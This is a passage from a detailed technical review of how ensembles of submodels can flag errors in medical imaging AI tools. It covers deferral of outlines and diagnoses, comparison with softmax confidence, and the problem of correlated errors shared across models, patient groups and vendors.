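On kidney tumors and COVID-19 lesions, the outlines that remained after rejecting doubtful scans had a mean Dice more than 0.1 higher with the ensemble than with the single network's entropy, averaged over all possible rejection thresholds. Some of this improvement comes from the ensemble drawing better outlines. A hospital that added an ensemble only to monitor a purchased tool would still use that tool's outlines, so it would benefit only from the better ranking of doubtful scans.

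The benchmark also tests separately whether a method can recognize unusual scans and whether it can find bad outlines. One method measured how far a scan's internal representation lay from those of the training scans. It was the best on most datasets at recognizing unusual scans but was not among the best at finding bad outlines. Many scans from unfamiliar hospitals still get good outlines, and some familiar scans get bad ones.

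Some of the prostate scans were taken with a coil inside the rectum, which changes the appearance of the image and was absent from the training data. The networks failed badly on these scans, but often in different ways, so the poor overlap between their outlines made the failures detectable. On some kidney scans, however, all the networks outlined the same wrong region, so comparing their outlines did not reveal the error.

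### How much of the scan to defer

A person can review an outline in parts, unlike a yes-or-no diagnosis, which is deferred as a whole. Both Gottlich and colleagues and Zenk and colleagues accepted or rejected each scan as a whole. Rejecting the whole scan wastes the reviewer's effort if a tool outlines a hundred structures and gets only three of them wrong.

Hémon, Boussot and colleagues (2026), in *IMPACT-Seg*, deferred individual structures. Their tool outlines 126 organs, bones, muscles and vessels on CT, MRI and the lower-quality CT scans taken during radiotherapy. They counted an outline with a Dice score below 0.7 as a failure, and looked for failures on CT and MRI collections that none of the networks had seen in training. For each point in the image, the software calculated the share of the five fold models that did not choose the most common label, then averaged this share over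 the structure.

This disagreement detected errors best among the warning signals tested, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94. Reviewing the 20% of structures with the most disagreement caught 75% to 81% of the failures, about four times as many as reviewing a random 20% would catch. The other signals included the entropy of a single network's output and disagreement between two network designs, one that analyzes five neighboring slices at a time and one that analyzes a three-dimensional block.

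These figures exclude structures that the tool missed completely, because the score is an average over the outlined region and a structure without an outline has no score. Hémon and colleagues report these cases separately as undetectable failures. A missing organ may matter more to a radiotherapy plan than a badly drawn border, so a hospital would need another way to detect missing organs, such as a list of those that should appear in each type of scan.

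Systems can also defer individual pixels. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) tested this on retinal photographs, where the task is to outline blood vessels. The best combination of uncertainty score and deferral rule deferred 25% of the pixels and reduced the error rate among the rest by about 80%. The rule mattered as much as the score. For one of the uncertainty scores, a single cut-off for all images deferred 33% of the pixels and lowered the error rate by 26.5%, while a rule that prioritized pixels with a probability near 0.5 deferred only 11% and lowered it by 48.8%.

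In that test of 20 images, Maganti found that comparing the outlines of flipped and rotated copies of an image detected errors better than an ensemble of five networks. Maganti and Gowda (2026) repeated the comparison on four datasets in *A Decision-Aware Evaluation Protocol for Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* and found the same result only on the original retinal images. The ensemble detected errors better on a larger retinal dataset and on photographs of skin lesions, and there was no significant difference on polyps in colonoscopy images.

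Maganti and Gowda also kept the predictions fixed and changed only the unit of review, for example from single pixels to square blocks. On the original retinal images, the best uncertainty method changed in 62.9% of the settings they tried. On polyps, one method caught 46% of the errors when the reviewer was given fixed blocks and 80% when given the most doubtful patches of about the same size. Reviewers don't check CT scans one pixel at a time, so a pixel-based ranking of methods may be a poor guide to which one a hospital should use.

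Some of the remaining apparent errors may reflect ambiguity in the reference labels. Two human observers disagreed on 5.3% of the retinal pixels, nearly all of them within two pixels of a vessel's edge. On these pixels, every uncertainty score was close to chance at predicting mistakes, and agreement among submodels can't establish where a border lies when experts disagree about it.

None of these pixel-level experiments used radiology images, but the choice of a review unit arises for any outline.

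According to *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026), quality scores for whole outlines do not specify how much of an image a reviewer should see or what share of the errors would then remain unseen. A hospital needs to know both before deciding how many reviewers to assign.

### Checking an outline from outside

In all the outlining studies so far, the submodels are parts or variants of the tool being tested. *Cross-Model Agreement as a Deployment-Time Reliability Signal for Automatic Polyp Segmentation* (Gupta and Singla, 2026) comes closer to the Stanford design. It treats one network as the primary model and uses a separately trained network, the referee, to outline the same polyp. The Dice score between the two outlines serves as the warning. This method needs only the primary model's finished outline, so it would also work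 on a closed product.

On 1,223 colonoscopy images from four public datasets, the error-detection AUROC was 0.923 for a referee with the same architecture as the primary model and 0.960 for one with a different architecture. It was 0.863 for a third referee, a large pretrained network called MedSAM. MedSAM needs a box marking the area to examine, and the team drew that box around the primary model's outline, so if the outline was in the wrong place, the box was too.

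Much of the success came from easy cases in which at least one network outlined nothing. Without them, the AUROC fell to 0.783 for the first referee and 0.876 for the second. Hémon and colleagues could not score such cases, but an outside referee handles them well because it can outline something that the primary model missed.

Gupta and Singla assigned an agreement of 0 when both models' outlines were empty. That makes sense if every image contains a polyp. In a hospital where most patients have no lesion, the rule would flag every healthy patient whom both models read correctly. Counting two empty outlines as full agreement would avoid this, but lesions that both models missed would not be flagged.

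In *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026), Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues combined three existing programs from different developers that outline the hippocampus on MRI. The hippocampus is a small structure deep in the brain that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. Two of the programs are neural networks, and the third matches the scan to a set of brains that experts have already labeled. The programs also learned from different groups of patients, which should make them more independent than five folds of one network.

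The team counted an outline as a failure if its Dice score was below 0.82. The entropy of the programs' averaged output flagged 91.7% of the failures, and 44.2% of its flags were correct. Variance and mutual information, the standard measures of disagreement, each flagged 83% of the failures, and about 35% of their flags were correct. In 100 scans, the entropy score would produce about 35 flags, of which 15 would be failures and 20 false alarms. Whether that saves time depends on how quickly someone can check and correct an outline compared with drawing one by hand.

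These percentages are imprecise. The three datasets contained 59 people, or 118 hippocampi, and the team used 30% of them to set the thresholds. The remaining 83 or so hippocampi probably included little more than a dozen failures.

The study also didn't test an outside monitor. The outline it evaluated averaged those from the same three programs, and the team had to modify the programs' code to get the probabilities for the entropy score. A hospital can't modify a closed product this way, though it could still compare the finished outlines.

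All these teams worked with stored images, and none showed a flag to a radiologist. Maganti and Gowda state that their error reductions assume a reviewer can correct whatever the software defers, much as the Stanford team assumed a perfect second look. Gottlich and colleagues call a prospective study essential. None of these cancer and organ-outlining studies ran several independent submodels against a closed radiology product, as a hospital that had bought one would need to do.

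## Does disagreement add to a model's own confidence score?

A network that detects bleeds or tumors already computes a softmax score for its answer. A monitoring ensemble requires several training runs and thousands of labeled scans, so it is worth building only if it catches errors that people would miss using the softmax score alone. Suppose a tool wrongly reports "no hemorrhage" on two scans, with a softmax score of 0.55 on one and 0.98 on the other. Anyone who could see the scores would double-check the scan at 0.55 without help from submodels. The ensemble is useful if it also flags errors like the one at 0.98.

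### A hard score to beat

In 2022, Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on six medical datasets. One was the softmax score of a single network, and another came from ensembles of three networks. Others came from repeated runs of one network with some connections randomly switched off, and from a second network trained to predict how confident the first should be. None of the eight alternatives consistently detected errors better than the softmax score. The team repeated the test for six of the nine scores with two other architectures and got the same result.

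The ensembles did improve the classifications themselves:

| Task | Measure | Single network | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on small CT images | Accuracy | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Colon tissue under the microscope | Accuracy | 83.8% | 85.3% |
| Kidney cells under the microscope | Accuracy | 66.3% | 68.2% |
| Breast ultrasound | Accuracy | 74.0% | 74.2% |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays | AUROC | 0.871 | 0.877 |
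| Diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs | AUROC | 0.899 | 0.918 |

The team judged error detection by the AUROC, which doesn't reward this extra accuracy, and on that measure the ensembles had no consistent advantage.

The softmax score was hard to beat but not very good. Its error-detection AUROC was above 0.75 on every dataset, but even with false alarms on 20% of the correct results, every score the team used missed a large share of the errors on most datasets.

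The test doesn't show whether disagreement is that signal, because the team scored each ensemble by its average softmax score for the chosen answer and ignored how far the three networks differed. The team also tested each ensemble on its own errors. Averaging tends to correct mistakes that only one network makes, which are the mistakes disagreement exposes best. A monitoring ensemble doesn't change the primary model's answers, so those mistakes remain for it to detect.

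In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) ran a similar comparison on general image classification. Five of their six datasets contain everyday images, such as animals and house numbers, and the sixth contains microscope images of tissue. They also tested distribution shifts, including corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, and entirely new classes. Softmax scores were the best or close to the best on everything except new classes. They measured performance with the AURC, which does reward accuracy, so the choice of measure can't explain why softmax did so well in both studies.

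Jaeger and colleagues tested a form of disagreement. They ran one network 50 times with some connections randomly switched off, measured the runs' disagreement by mutual information, and compared it with the runs' average softmax score. With a convolutional network, the average score had the lower (better) AURC on all six familiar test sets and on all six shifted ones that kept the same classes. On the tissue images, the AURC was 0.0069 for the average score and 0.0074 for mutual information. Under distribution shift, it was 0.151 and 0.164, respectively.

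Mutual information didn't show the expected advantage on unfamiliar images. But the team didn't test ensembles of separately trained networks, and Fort and colleagues found that runs of a single network tend to give much the same answers.

### Five networks on thyroid ultrasound

Sadib and colleagues tested this question more directly, using five separately trained networks that classify thyroid nodules as benign or malignant. The dataset contains 5,000 ultrasound images, 71.5% of them malignant, and the networks received only the marked area around each nodule. In each of five rounds, the team trained the networks on 3,000 images, used 1,000 for calibration and other settings, and tested on the remaining 1,000. They then ranked the same ensemble predictions by mutual information, by variance and by the softmax score of the averaged output.

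The table also shows what happened when each score became part of a rule for biopsies. The rule sends doubtful images to a radiologist and gives the rest an automatic recommendation for or against a biopsy:

| Score | AURC (lower is better) | Images sent to a radiologist | Malignant images with advice against biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, five networks | 0.045 | 31.1% | 0.39% |
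| Variance, five networks | 0.036 | 30.0% | 0.22% |
| Softmax score of the average, five networks | 0.031 | 32.3% | 0.14% |
| Softmax score, single network | 0.032 | 33.3% | 0.26% |

The last row is the strongest evidence for the skeptic. A single network's own score ranked errors better than either measure of disagreement among five networks. Averaging the five outputs improved only slightly on the single network.

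The differences matter less once the scores are part of the rule, because the rule also sends images with a mid-range average probability to a radiologist. Of 3,574 malignant images, the rule advised against a biopsy for 14 when it used mutual information, about eight when it used variance and about five when it used the softmax score. These numbers are so small that the confidence intervals overlap.

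The five networks may also have been too similar for a fair test of disagreement. They had the same architecture, pretrained weights and training images, and differed only in their random seeds. The Stanford submodels at least had different architectures. The dataset also doesn't identify patients, so images of one patient could have been in both the training and test sets.

Disagreement might do better under distribution shift. The team tested the ensemble on 614 images from another dataset without changing the thresholds. The AUROC for cancer fell from 0.94 to 0.79, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies rose from 0.014 to 0.190. A mutual information threshold expected to pass about half the images passed only 20.5%. In all, 83.7% of the images went to a radiologist, so the rise in disagreement gave a clear warning of the shift.

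It was a poorer guide to which individual results to trust. Of the 94 images that still got an automatic recommendation for biopsy, 72 (76.6%) showed malignant nodules, against a target of 95%. With a looser threshold, meant to let 80% of images through, only 62.4% of biopsy recommendations were for malignant nodules. Part of the drop is due to the smaller share of cancers in the new dataset. Applying the ensemble's original error rates to that share gives about 83%, so the remaining gap of roughly 20 points between 83% and 62.4% comes from the networks doing worse on unfamiliar images.

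The team didn't run the variance or softmax rules on the second dataset, so the comparison of the three scores covers only familiar images. Disagreement could still be the better score under distribution shift.

### Two images of the same breast finding

In *Does Image Disagreement Help Decide Which Breast Ultrasound Predictions to Defer?*, Nazarov, Gharib and colleagues (2026) asked whether disagreement helps someone who already knows the average score. They compared one model's scores for two images of the same patient's finding, so the study is only indirect evidence about submodels. Comparing two images can show that a result depends on the view, but it can miss a gap in the model's training because the gap affects both scores.

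The 811 patients, 265 of whom had cancer, came from the Brazilian National Cancer Institute. Each patient's score was the average of their two image scores, and the model called the finding malignant if the average was at least 0.5. The team trained two error predictors. The first used only the margin, which is the distance of the average from 0.5, and the second also used the gap between the two image scores. The team built each predictor with both logistic regression and gradient boosting.

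| | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|
| AUGRC, margin only | 2.995% | 3.056% |
| AUGRC, margin and disagreement | 2.984% | 3.011% |
| 95% interval for the difference, in percentage points | −0.056 to 0.033 | −0.131 to 0.038 |
| Errors left after deferring a tenth of patients, margin only | 67 | 65 |
| Errors left, margin and disagreement | 67 | 64 |
| Errors left if deferral were random | 84.7 | 87.4 |

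The margin was useful, but adding disagreement improved it very little. The gains from disagreement were a little larger when the team repeated the test with 12 simpler image measurements (0.131 and 0.102 points), but both intervals still included zero. When the team held out one scanner at a time, disagreement helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Neither signal dealt well with confident errors. In a run with a cut-off fixed on other patients, the logistic model using only the margin deferred 76 patients, 44 of whom had cancer. It kept another 46 patients whose cancers it had called benign. Adding disagreement reduced the number of cancer patients it kept by one.

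A large disagreement between two submodels already shows up as an average score close to 0.5. If both scores lie between 0 and 1 and their average has a margin (distance from 0.5) of m, they can differ by at most 1 − 2m. An average of 0.95 has a margin of 0.45, so the scores can differ by at most 0.10. An average of 0.60 allows a gap of up to 0.80.

A similar limit applies to submodels. If one of five submodels gives a probability of 0, the average can't exceed 0.8, even if the other four give 1. This limit contributed to the overlap between spread and mean in the prostate study by Fransen and colleagues.

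### Errors that another model makes

The arithmetic doesn't limit how far a primary model's score can differ from those of a separate ensemble. The primary model can give "no hemorrhage" a score of 0.98 while all five submodels give it 0.05. None of these tests covers that case, because in each one the confidence score and the errors came from the same model or ensemble.

A fair test would group scans by the primary model's softmax score and compare error rates with and without submodel disagreement within each group. For example, if results with scores above 0.95 are wrong more often when the submodels contradict them, disagreement adds information that the score doesn't contain.

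Fang and colleagues had most of what they needed to run this test at Stanford, since one of their two primary models was open-source and they had trained it themselves. Their preprint doesn't compare agreement with that model's own score, or the submodels' votes with their averaged probability. The thyroid results suggest that the averaged probability would rank errors better, though the advantage could be smaller for submodels of different architectures.

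Disagreement has done better on outlines, where it beat the entropy of a single network in tests by Zenk and colleagues and by Hémon and colleagues. An outlining network scores every point in the image, and averaging thousands of these scores into one number is a crude way to judge a shape. The objection is therefore strongest for yes-or-no diagnoses, such as hemorrhage detection.

### When the hospital has no score

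Hospitals never see the softmax score from many closed products, including the FDA-cleared tool at Stanford, so a monitoring ensemble for these products only has to be better than no warning, not better than softmax. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes one such product, Siemens's syngo.CT Brain Hemorrhage VB60, which displays a single image with either "suspected bleeding" or "processing completed".

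The vendor could release the score, which would be much cheaper than having every hospital train its own submodels. Fang and colleagues write in their policy brief that vendors are often hesitant to reveal details of a model's inner components, and they suggest that policymakers consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring. But a confidence score is an output, and releasing it for each scan would reveal far less than releasing the weights or the training data. The regulatory category may be a bigger obstacle, since the FDA's definition of triage software seems not to allow a score.

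Siemens has built a prototype that shows a confidence score from 50% to 100%. The score combines the distance from the cut-off with an estimate of the model's internal uncertainty. Radiologists at the University Hospital of Würzburg tried it on 2,960 head CTs. Treating every result below 60% as suspicious would have meant checking 73 more scans. The article reports that this would have found seven more bleeds but left only three fewer missed, although these two numbers should be the same. Depending on which is right, a radiologist would check about 10 or 24 scans for each extra bleed found.

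With the threshold, the prototype still missed about 16 of the roughly 20 bleeds it had missed without it. On these scans, the software was wrong but reported a confidence of 60% or more. A separate ensemble could be useful in these cases, though nobody ran one on them. The threshold's benefit may also be a bit overstated, because the team chose 60% after trying ten thresholds on patients from the same study.

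A released score would need enough decimal places. Jaeger and colleagues found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounded many of the highest softmax scores to exactly 1, so those results could no longer be ranked against each other. For one very accurate network, the error-detection AUROC was 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, 0.86 with 32-bit numbers and 0.69 with 16-bit numbers. A product that displayed confidence in whole percentages could lose even more of the ranking. Hospitals would also need the cut-off for each finding to interpret the score.

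Even with these details, the score would come from the same network as the diagnosis, and the thyroid study shows that calibration can deteriorate badly on unfamiliar images. A hospital that can get the score should probably start with it and add submodels only if their disagreement reveals errors among high-scoring cases in its own patients.

### Why not diagnose with the submodels?

The opposite objection is that if the submodels catch many of the tool's errors, the hospital could drop the tool and use the submodels instead.

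But a warning can be wrong more often than a diagnosis and still be useful. If the submodels contradict a correct result, having a radiologist check it takes a little time, but replacing it with the submodels' answer introduces an error.

The Stanford figures show how much this matters. For negative results, Fang and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy of 3.4%, 1.4% and 0.41% at prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%, with false-alarm rates of 1.1%, 1.3% and 1.4%. Together with the figures for positive results, these are enough to estimate what would happen if the submodels overruled the cleared tool on every flagged scan and no radiologist checked:

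| Per 10,000 scans | 30% prevalence | 15% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed bleeds corrected | 229 | 115 | 37 |
| Detected bleeds lost | 89 | 45 | 14 |
| False positives corrected | 84 | 98 | 113 |
| New false positives | 110 | 130 | 140 |
| Change in total errors | −114 | −38 | +4 |

The tool's sensitivity would rise from 59.5% to about 64%, and its specificity would fall from 96.3% to about 96%. This is a small improvement, since a missed bleed is worse than a false positive. But at 5% prevalence, the total number of errors would hardly change, so the published gain in accuracy at that prevalence comes from assuming that a radiologist tells justified flags from false alarms.

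Replacing the tool with a majority vote of the submodels is harder to judge because the preprint doesn't give the submodels' own diagnostic accuracy. Larson told Carey that the team evaluated the ensemble by how well it predicts whether the primary model is right, since that is its purpose.

Based on the published counts, a majority vote of the submodels would have had a sensitivity between about 64% and 88% and a specificity between about 54% and 96%. The ranges are wide because the counts often show that at least one submodel disagreed with the tool but not whether at least three did. At the high end, the submodels would be clearly better than the tool, while at the low end they would report a bleed in nearly half the patients without one. A hospital that builds a monitor should measure the accuracy of the majority vote early, on the same labeled scans it uses to set the thresholds.

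The tool at Stanford had FDA clearance, while the submodels were research models trained on data licensed for academic and non-commercial use. A hospital would have to resolve the submodels' regulatory status and licensing before using them to diagnose patients. It might have to do the same before using them as a monitor, because a flag can also influence a diagnosis, although the cleared tool would still provide the result.

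Keeping the check separate also has some value. A detector that combined the tool and the submodels might be more accurate than either, but the hospital would then need another way to check it. A separate ensemble also gives the hospital a comparison that the vendor doesn't control. Akshay Chaudhari, another senior author of the Stanford study, told Carey that he hopes to tell the developers about failures so they can fix some in the next version.

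If the submodels proved more accurate, the hospital could reverse the roles and use the purchased tool to check their majority vote. This would change the answer shown to the radiologist, but a flag based on conflict between the two answers would still appear on the same scans.

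## When all the models are wrong together

Submodels can't expose a mistake that all of them make, whether they check the tool or replace it. When they share an error, the agreement level is 100% and the radiologist sees a green signal. Shared errors limit what any monitoring ensemble can catch, and they are much more common than they would be if five submodels erred independently.

### What five votes are worth

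Suppose that each of five submodels misses 20% of hemorrhages and that, among patients with a hemorrhage, their misses are independent. All five would then miss only 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, of hemorrhages. At Stanford, all five submodels missed 117 (22%) of the 532 hemorrhages that the FDA-cleared tool missed.

The two percentages aren't quite comparable, because Fang and colleagues don't report how many bleeds each submodel misses on its own. But their results allow a test that doesn't need this number. If the errors were independent, the submodels would do as well on the bleeds that the tool missed as on the bleeds that it found. The two approximate figures below are calculations from the published gains and false-alarm rates:

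| Scans | Number | All five submodels answer "hemorrhage" |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed that the tool found | 783 | 81% |
| Bleed that the tool missed | 532 | about 19% |
| No bleed, and the tool reported none | 1,544 | about 1.6% |
| No bleed, but the tool reported one | 60 | 35% |

All five submodels found a bleed four times as often when the tool also found it, and they were over 20 times as likely to report a nonexistent bleed when the tool also reported one. If the submodels' errors were independent of the tool's, the first two percentages would be about equal, and so would the last two.

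This weakens agreement as evidence. When all five submodels confirm a negative result, the odds of a missed bleed change as follows:

odds after = odds before × (share of missed bleeds with full agreement ÷ share of correct negatives with full agreement)

At Stanford, the ratio in brackets is 22.0% ÷ 54.9%, or 0.40. Five independent submodels that each missed 20% of bleeds and cleared 90% of healthy patients would have a ratio of (0.2 ÷ 0.9)⁵, or about 0.0005. One of them alone would have a ratio of 0.22, which is stronger evidence than all five Stanford submodels provide together. For the man who fell, a negative result with full agreement lowers a 5% chance of a bleed to 0.9% with the Stanford submodels. With the five independent submodels, the chance would fall to about 1 in 80,000.

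Fang and colleagues point out that the tool and all the submodels failed together in only 4% of all scans. But these 138 scans made up 23% of the tool's errors, which is the more relevant figure because the monitor is meant to find errors. The preprint does warn that full agreement on a wrong result could give clinicians false confidence.

### Easy and hard scans

Models don't have to influence one another to fail together. It is enough that some scans are harder than others. Suppose that each model has a 2% chance of error on easy scans, which make up 90% of the total, and an 80% chance on the other 10%. The average error rate is 9.8%. Even if the errors are independent within each group, the share of scans that all five models get wrong is:

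0.9 × 0.02⁵ + 0.1 × 0.8⁵ = 3.3%

If every scan had the same 9.8% error rate, all five models would be wrong together on 0.098⁵ of scans, or about 0.001%. The actual share is higher almost entirely because of the hard scans.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) developed a theory of such joint failures for software at NASA's Langley Research Center. Engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. Let θ be the chance that a newly written version, or a newly trained network, fails on a particular input. For two versions produced in the same way:

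share of inputs on which both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often the models would fail together if their errors were independent. The variance can't be negative, so differences in difficulty can only make joint failures more common. In the example, they raise the share from 0.96% to 6.44%.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately developed programs fail independently and found that theirs did not. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found the same problem in programs written by language models, which tended to fail on the same inputs, especially those at the limits of what the task allowed.

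Adding submodels to the example reduces the shared errors, but slowly and at a price:

| Number of submodels | All wrong, if every scan is equally hard | All wrong, with easy and hard scans | Easy scans with at least one wrong submodel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% | 9.8% | 2% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 3.3% | 10% |
| 10 | almost 0% | 1.1% | 18% |
| 20 | almost 0% | 0.1% | 33% |

A hospital that flagged every disagreement among 20 submodels would flag about a third of the easy scans, and nearly all of those flags would be false alarms. A less sensitive threshold would avoid this but miss more of the hard scans.

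Even the slow improvement in the example assumes that each new submodel has an independent 20% chance of reading a hard scan correctly. The 80% error rate could also mean that every model of this kind misreads the same eight in ten hard scans and reads the rest correctly. Each model would be as accurate as before, but all of them would be wrong on the same 8% of all scans, whether the hospital ran five submodels or 500.

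Evidence from everyday photographs suggests that many hard cases are of this permanent kind. In *Trivial or impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) compared 13 networks that differed in, for example, architecture, random start and training images. The networks were about 69% accurate on average. If their errors had been independent and all photographs equally hard, there would probably have been no photograph among the 50,000 tested that all 13 got wrong. Instead, all 13 got the same 14.3% wrong (about 7,150 photographs) and another 48.2% right. Mistakes in the labels explained only a small part of this. The team found a similar pattern among 11 models chosen to be as different as possible.

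When Meding and colleagues removed the photographs that were very easy or very hard for the networks, many pairs of networks made nearly independent errors on the rest. Disagreement is therefore most informative for cases of medium difficulty. Agreement can be misleading on the hardest cases, as in the example with easy and hard scans, where a unanimous answer on a hard scan is almost always wrong. Real hard scans are probably less extreme, but agreement among the submodels should still count for less on the man's scan than the average figures suggest, because his radiologist can already see a doubtful streak.

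### Why submodels make the same mistakes

Fang and colleagues found that the 138 unanimous failures were mostly extremely subtle hemorrhages and features that strongly resembled hemorrhages. A faint bleed gives every network little signal to detect. One more submodel might still detect it, but not if the scanner failed to record it. A look-alike such as a calcium deposit can be perfectly visible, but networks that have learned to treat bright areas as blood will all misread it in the same way.

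In their policy brief, Fang and colleagues write that the monitor's errors usually occur on scans that radiologists also find difficult. If so, the radiologist is a weak safeguard when the green signal is wrong. This seems more worrying for faint bleeds than for look-alikes, which even the first-year resident in the Danish study handled better than the tool.

The five Stanford submodels also learned from the same RSNA scans, so they all saw few examples of any type of bleed that is rare in that dataset. The labels are another shared source of error. Occasional mistakes by the volunteer radiologists would mostly cancel out in training. But if the volunteers had regularly overlooked thin streaks along the skull, every submodel would have learned to treat such streaks as normal.

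Submodels with different architectures still share many errors. Meding and colleagues measured how far two networks' errors overlap on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap. Changing the architecture left the overlap at about 0.7, almost the same as changing a minor hardware setting. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that architecture had a somewhat larger effect.

Finally, the submodels may have learned the same shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. For example, if most of the training scans with bleeds came from one type of scanner, networks could learn to recognize the scanner. Lal-Trehan Estrada, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble Variability as a Signal of Confounding in Medical Imaging Models*, built versions of two datasets, one of retinal photographs and one of brain MRI, with increasingly strong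 shortcuts. As the shortcut grew stronger, the AUROCs of the networks in an ensemble moved closer together. The study measured overall performance rather than disagreement on individual images, but it suggests that a common shortcut can make an ensemble look more consistent.

More submodels of the same kind would cure few of these problems:

| Cause of the shared error | Would more submodels of the same kind help? | What might help |
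|---|---|---|
| Faint finding that is visible in the image | Sometimes | More training examples of faint findings |
| Finding too faint for the scanner to record | No | Thinner slices or a later scan |
| Look-alike | Rarely | Labeled examples of look-alikes |
| Gap in the common training data | No | Scans from other sources |
| Consistent labeling mistake | No | New labels from other experts |
| Similar architecture | No | Different architectures, though the effect is modest |
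| Common shortcut | No | Scans from places where the shortcut fails |

Buying the submodels from different companies wouldn't guarantee independence either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) compared three commercial systems on each of three tasks: recognizing speech commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of a text. On all 11 datasets, the three systems were wrong together more often than independence would predict. On one set of spoken digits, for instance, independent errors would have left all three wrong on 2.7% of recordings, but the actual figure was 12.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two language models from different companies that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong in one collection. Its authors knew of no public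 link between the two.

A better primary model may also make the monitor less useful. Toups and colleagues followed the commercial systems for three years. When one system improved, 27% of the errors it could have corrected were on cases that both competitors had also got wrong. Such cases made up only 10% of the errors it did correct. The improvements mostly removed errors that a comparison with the other two systems could have exposed. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* similarly found that more accurate models had more errors in common. So after a vendor updates its hemorrhage tool, a hospital can't assume that the submodels will still disagree with the same share of its mistakes.

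### One evidence report for 34 language models

In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when many models receive the same help. They gave 34 language models 169 multiple-choice radiology questions without images. Each model answered each question once on its own and once with a report on the evidence for each option. A separate AI system compiled the reports from Radiopaedia, a peer-reviewed radiology reference site, and all the models received the same report for each question.

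| | Question alone | With the common report |
|---|---|---|
| Median entropy of the answers | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Median share of models choosing the most common answer | 85% | 97% |
| Average share of models that were right | 74% | 81% |
| Questions with a correct majority | 153 | 149 |
| Questions that at least 80% of models got right | 50% | 72% |
| Questions that fewer than 40% of models got right | 9% | 11% |
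| Wrong answers with high consensus | 1 | 3 |

The entropy here uses natural logarithms, so 0.13 is the value when 33 of 34 models give the same answer and one differs. The report brought the models close to full agreement on a typical question.

The average model became more accurate, but the majority vote did not. Much of the improvement came from weaker models catching up, which does little for a majority that was already right. The small model Ministral-8B, for example, rose from 54% to 76%, while the much larger DeepSeek-R1 fell from 88% to 84%. The number of correct majorities fell from 153 to 149, too small a drop to show that the vote got worse. The published tables also conflict on some questions, including one where they list 31 of the 34 models as right but the majority as wrong.

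The report also sometimes led models toward a wrong answer. On 11 questions, agreement rose but the majority was wrong. The share of models that answered correctly fell noticeably on about 7% of questions, by as much as 79 percentage points.

Farajiamiri and colleagues counted a wrong answer as having high consensus if at least 80% of the models chose the same option and fewer than 40% were right. In one such case, a biopsy of a lung lesion had shown cancer from the digestive tract, but the question was about a second lesion elsewhere. With the report, 82% of the models called the second lesion a metastasis, compared with 94% without it. The correct answer was encapsulated fat necrosis, which is harmless.

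In another case, a patient with bone cancer had a sudden drop in blood pressure after surgery, and a scan showed blockages in the arteries of the lungs. When given the report, 82% of the models chose blood clots, the more common cause, but the blockages were tumor fragments. Farajiamiri and colleagues attribute the consensus in both cases to a striking detail or a common default diagnosis rather than false information in the evidence. Still, two of the three high-consensus errors occurred only when the models were given the report.

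These were language models without images, so the percentages can't be applied to a hemorrhage monitor. But a monitor's submodels can also have a common influence, such as the same pretrained network or image preparation method. If agreement rises after a developer adds a shared element like these, the developer still has to check whether shared errors have fallen, because the rise could just mean that the submodels have become less independent.

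### Unfamiliar scans

Distribution shift can make submodels disagree, or it can leave them agreeing on a wrong answer. Training forces networks to give similar answers on scans like those in the training set. On other scans, their answers depend more on chance factors such as their random starting weights, so the networks often disagree, as those in the kidney tumor ensemble at the Mayo Clinic did on an outside dataset.

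However, the networks may have all learned the same rule, and that rule may fail on the new scans. Contrast dye that remains in the brain after a procedure to remove a clot can look as bright as blood on CT. If the training set had no such patients, five networks that associate brightness with blood could all report a hemorrhage with high scores. Zenk and colleagues saw networks disagree on unusual prostate scans but make the same error on some kidney scans.

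Earlier experiments cited by Meding and colleagues suggest that networks' errors overlap less on unfamiliar images, but only partly. On three sets of images unlike the training data, the overlap was 0.48, 0.62 and 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. This fits the thyroid study, where the results that still passed the check on a second dataset were much less reliable.

A steady number of flags therefore doesn't rule out a shift. A new scanner setting that makes all the models miss thin bleeds could even reduce the number of flags, because submodels that used to detect such bleeds would now agree with the tool.

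### Patient groups

A patient group that is rare in the training data is a kind of distribution shift within one hospital. Fang and colleagues found that the Stanford monitor performed differently by gender, age and race, but their policy brief doesn't give the size of the differences or the groups with worse results.

Submodels can perform poorly on a group of patients in two ways, with opposite effects on the flag rate. If they disagree more often about these patients, the radiologist gets more flags and probably more false alarms. If they all make the same mistakes, the radiologist gets fewer flags and more false reassurance. A hospital that compared only flag rates could mistake the second problem for good performance.

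Skin disease research provides an example of the second pattern. Toups and colleagues compared several dermatology models with board-certified dermatologists on the same photographs. Earlier work had found that both were less accurate on darker skin. The models were also more often all right or all wrong together on darker skin. The dermatologists were all right or all wrong together more often than the models overall, but this did not vary with skin tone. The same level of agreement among these models would therefore be weaker evidence that they are right when the patient has darker skin.

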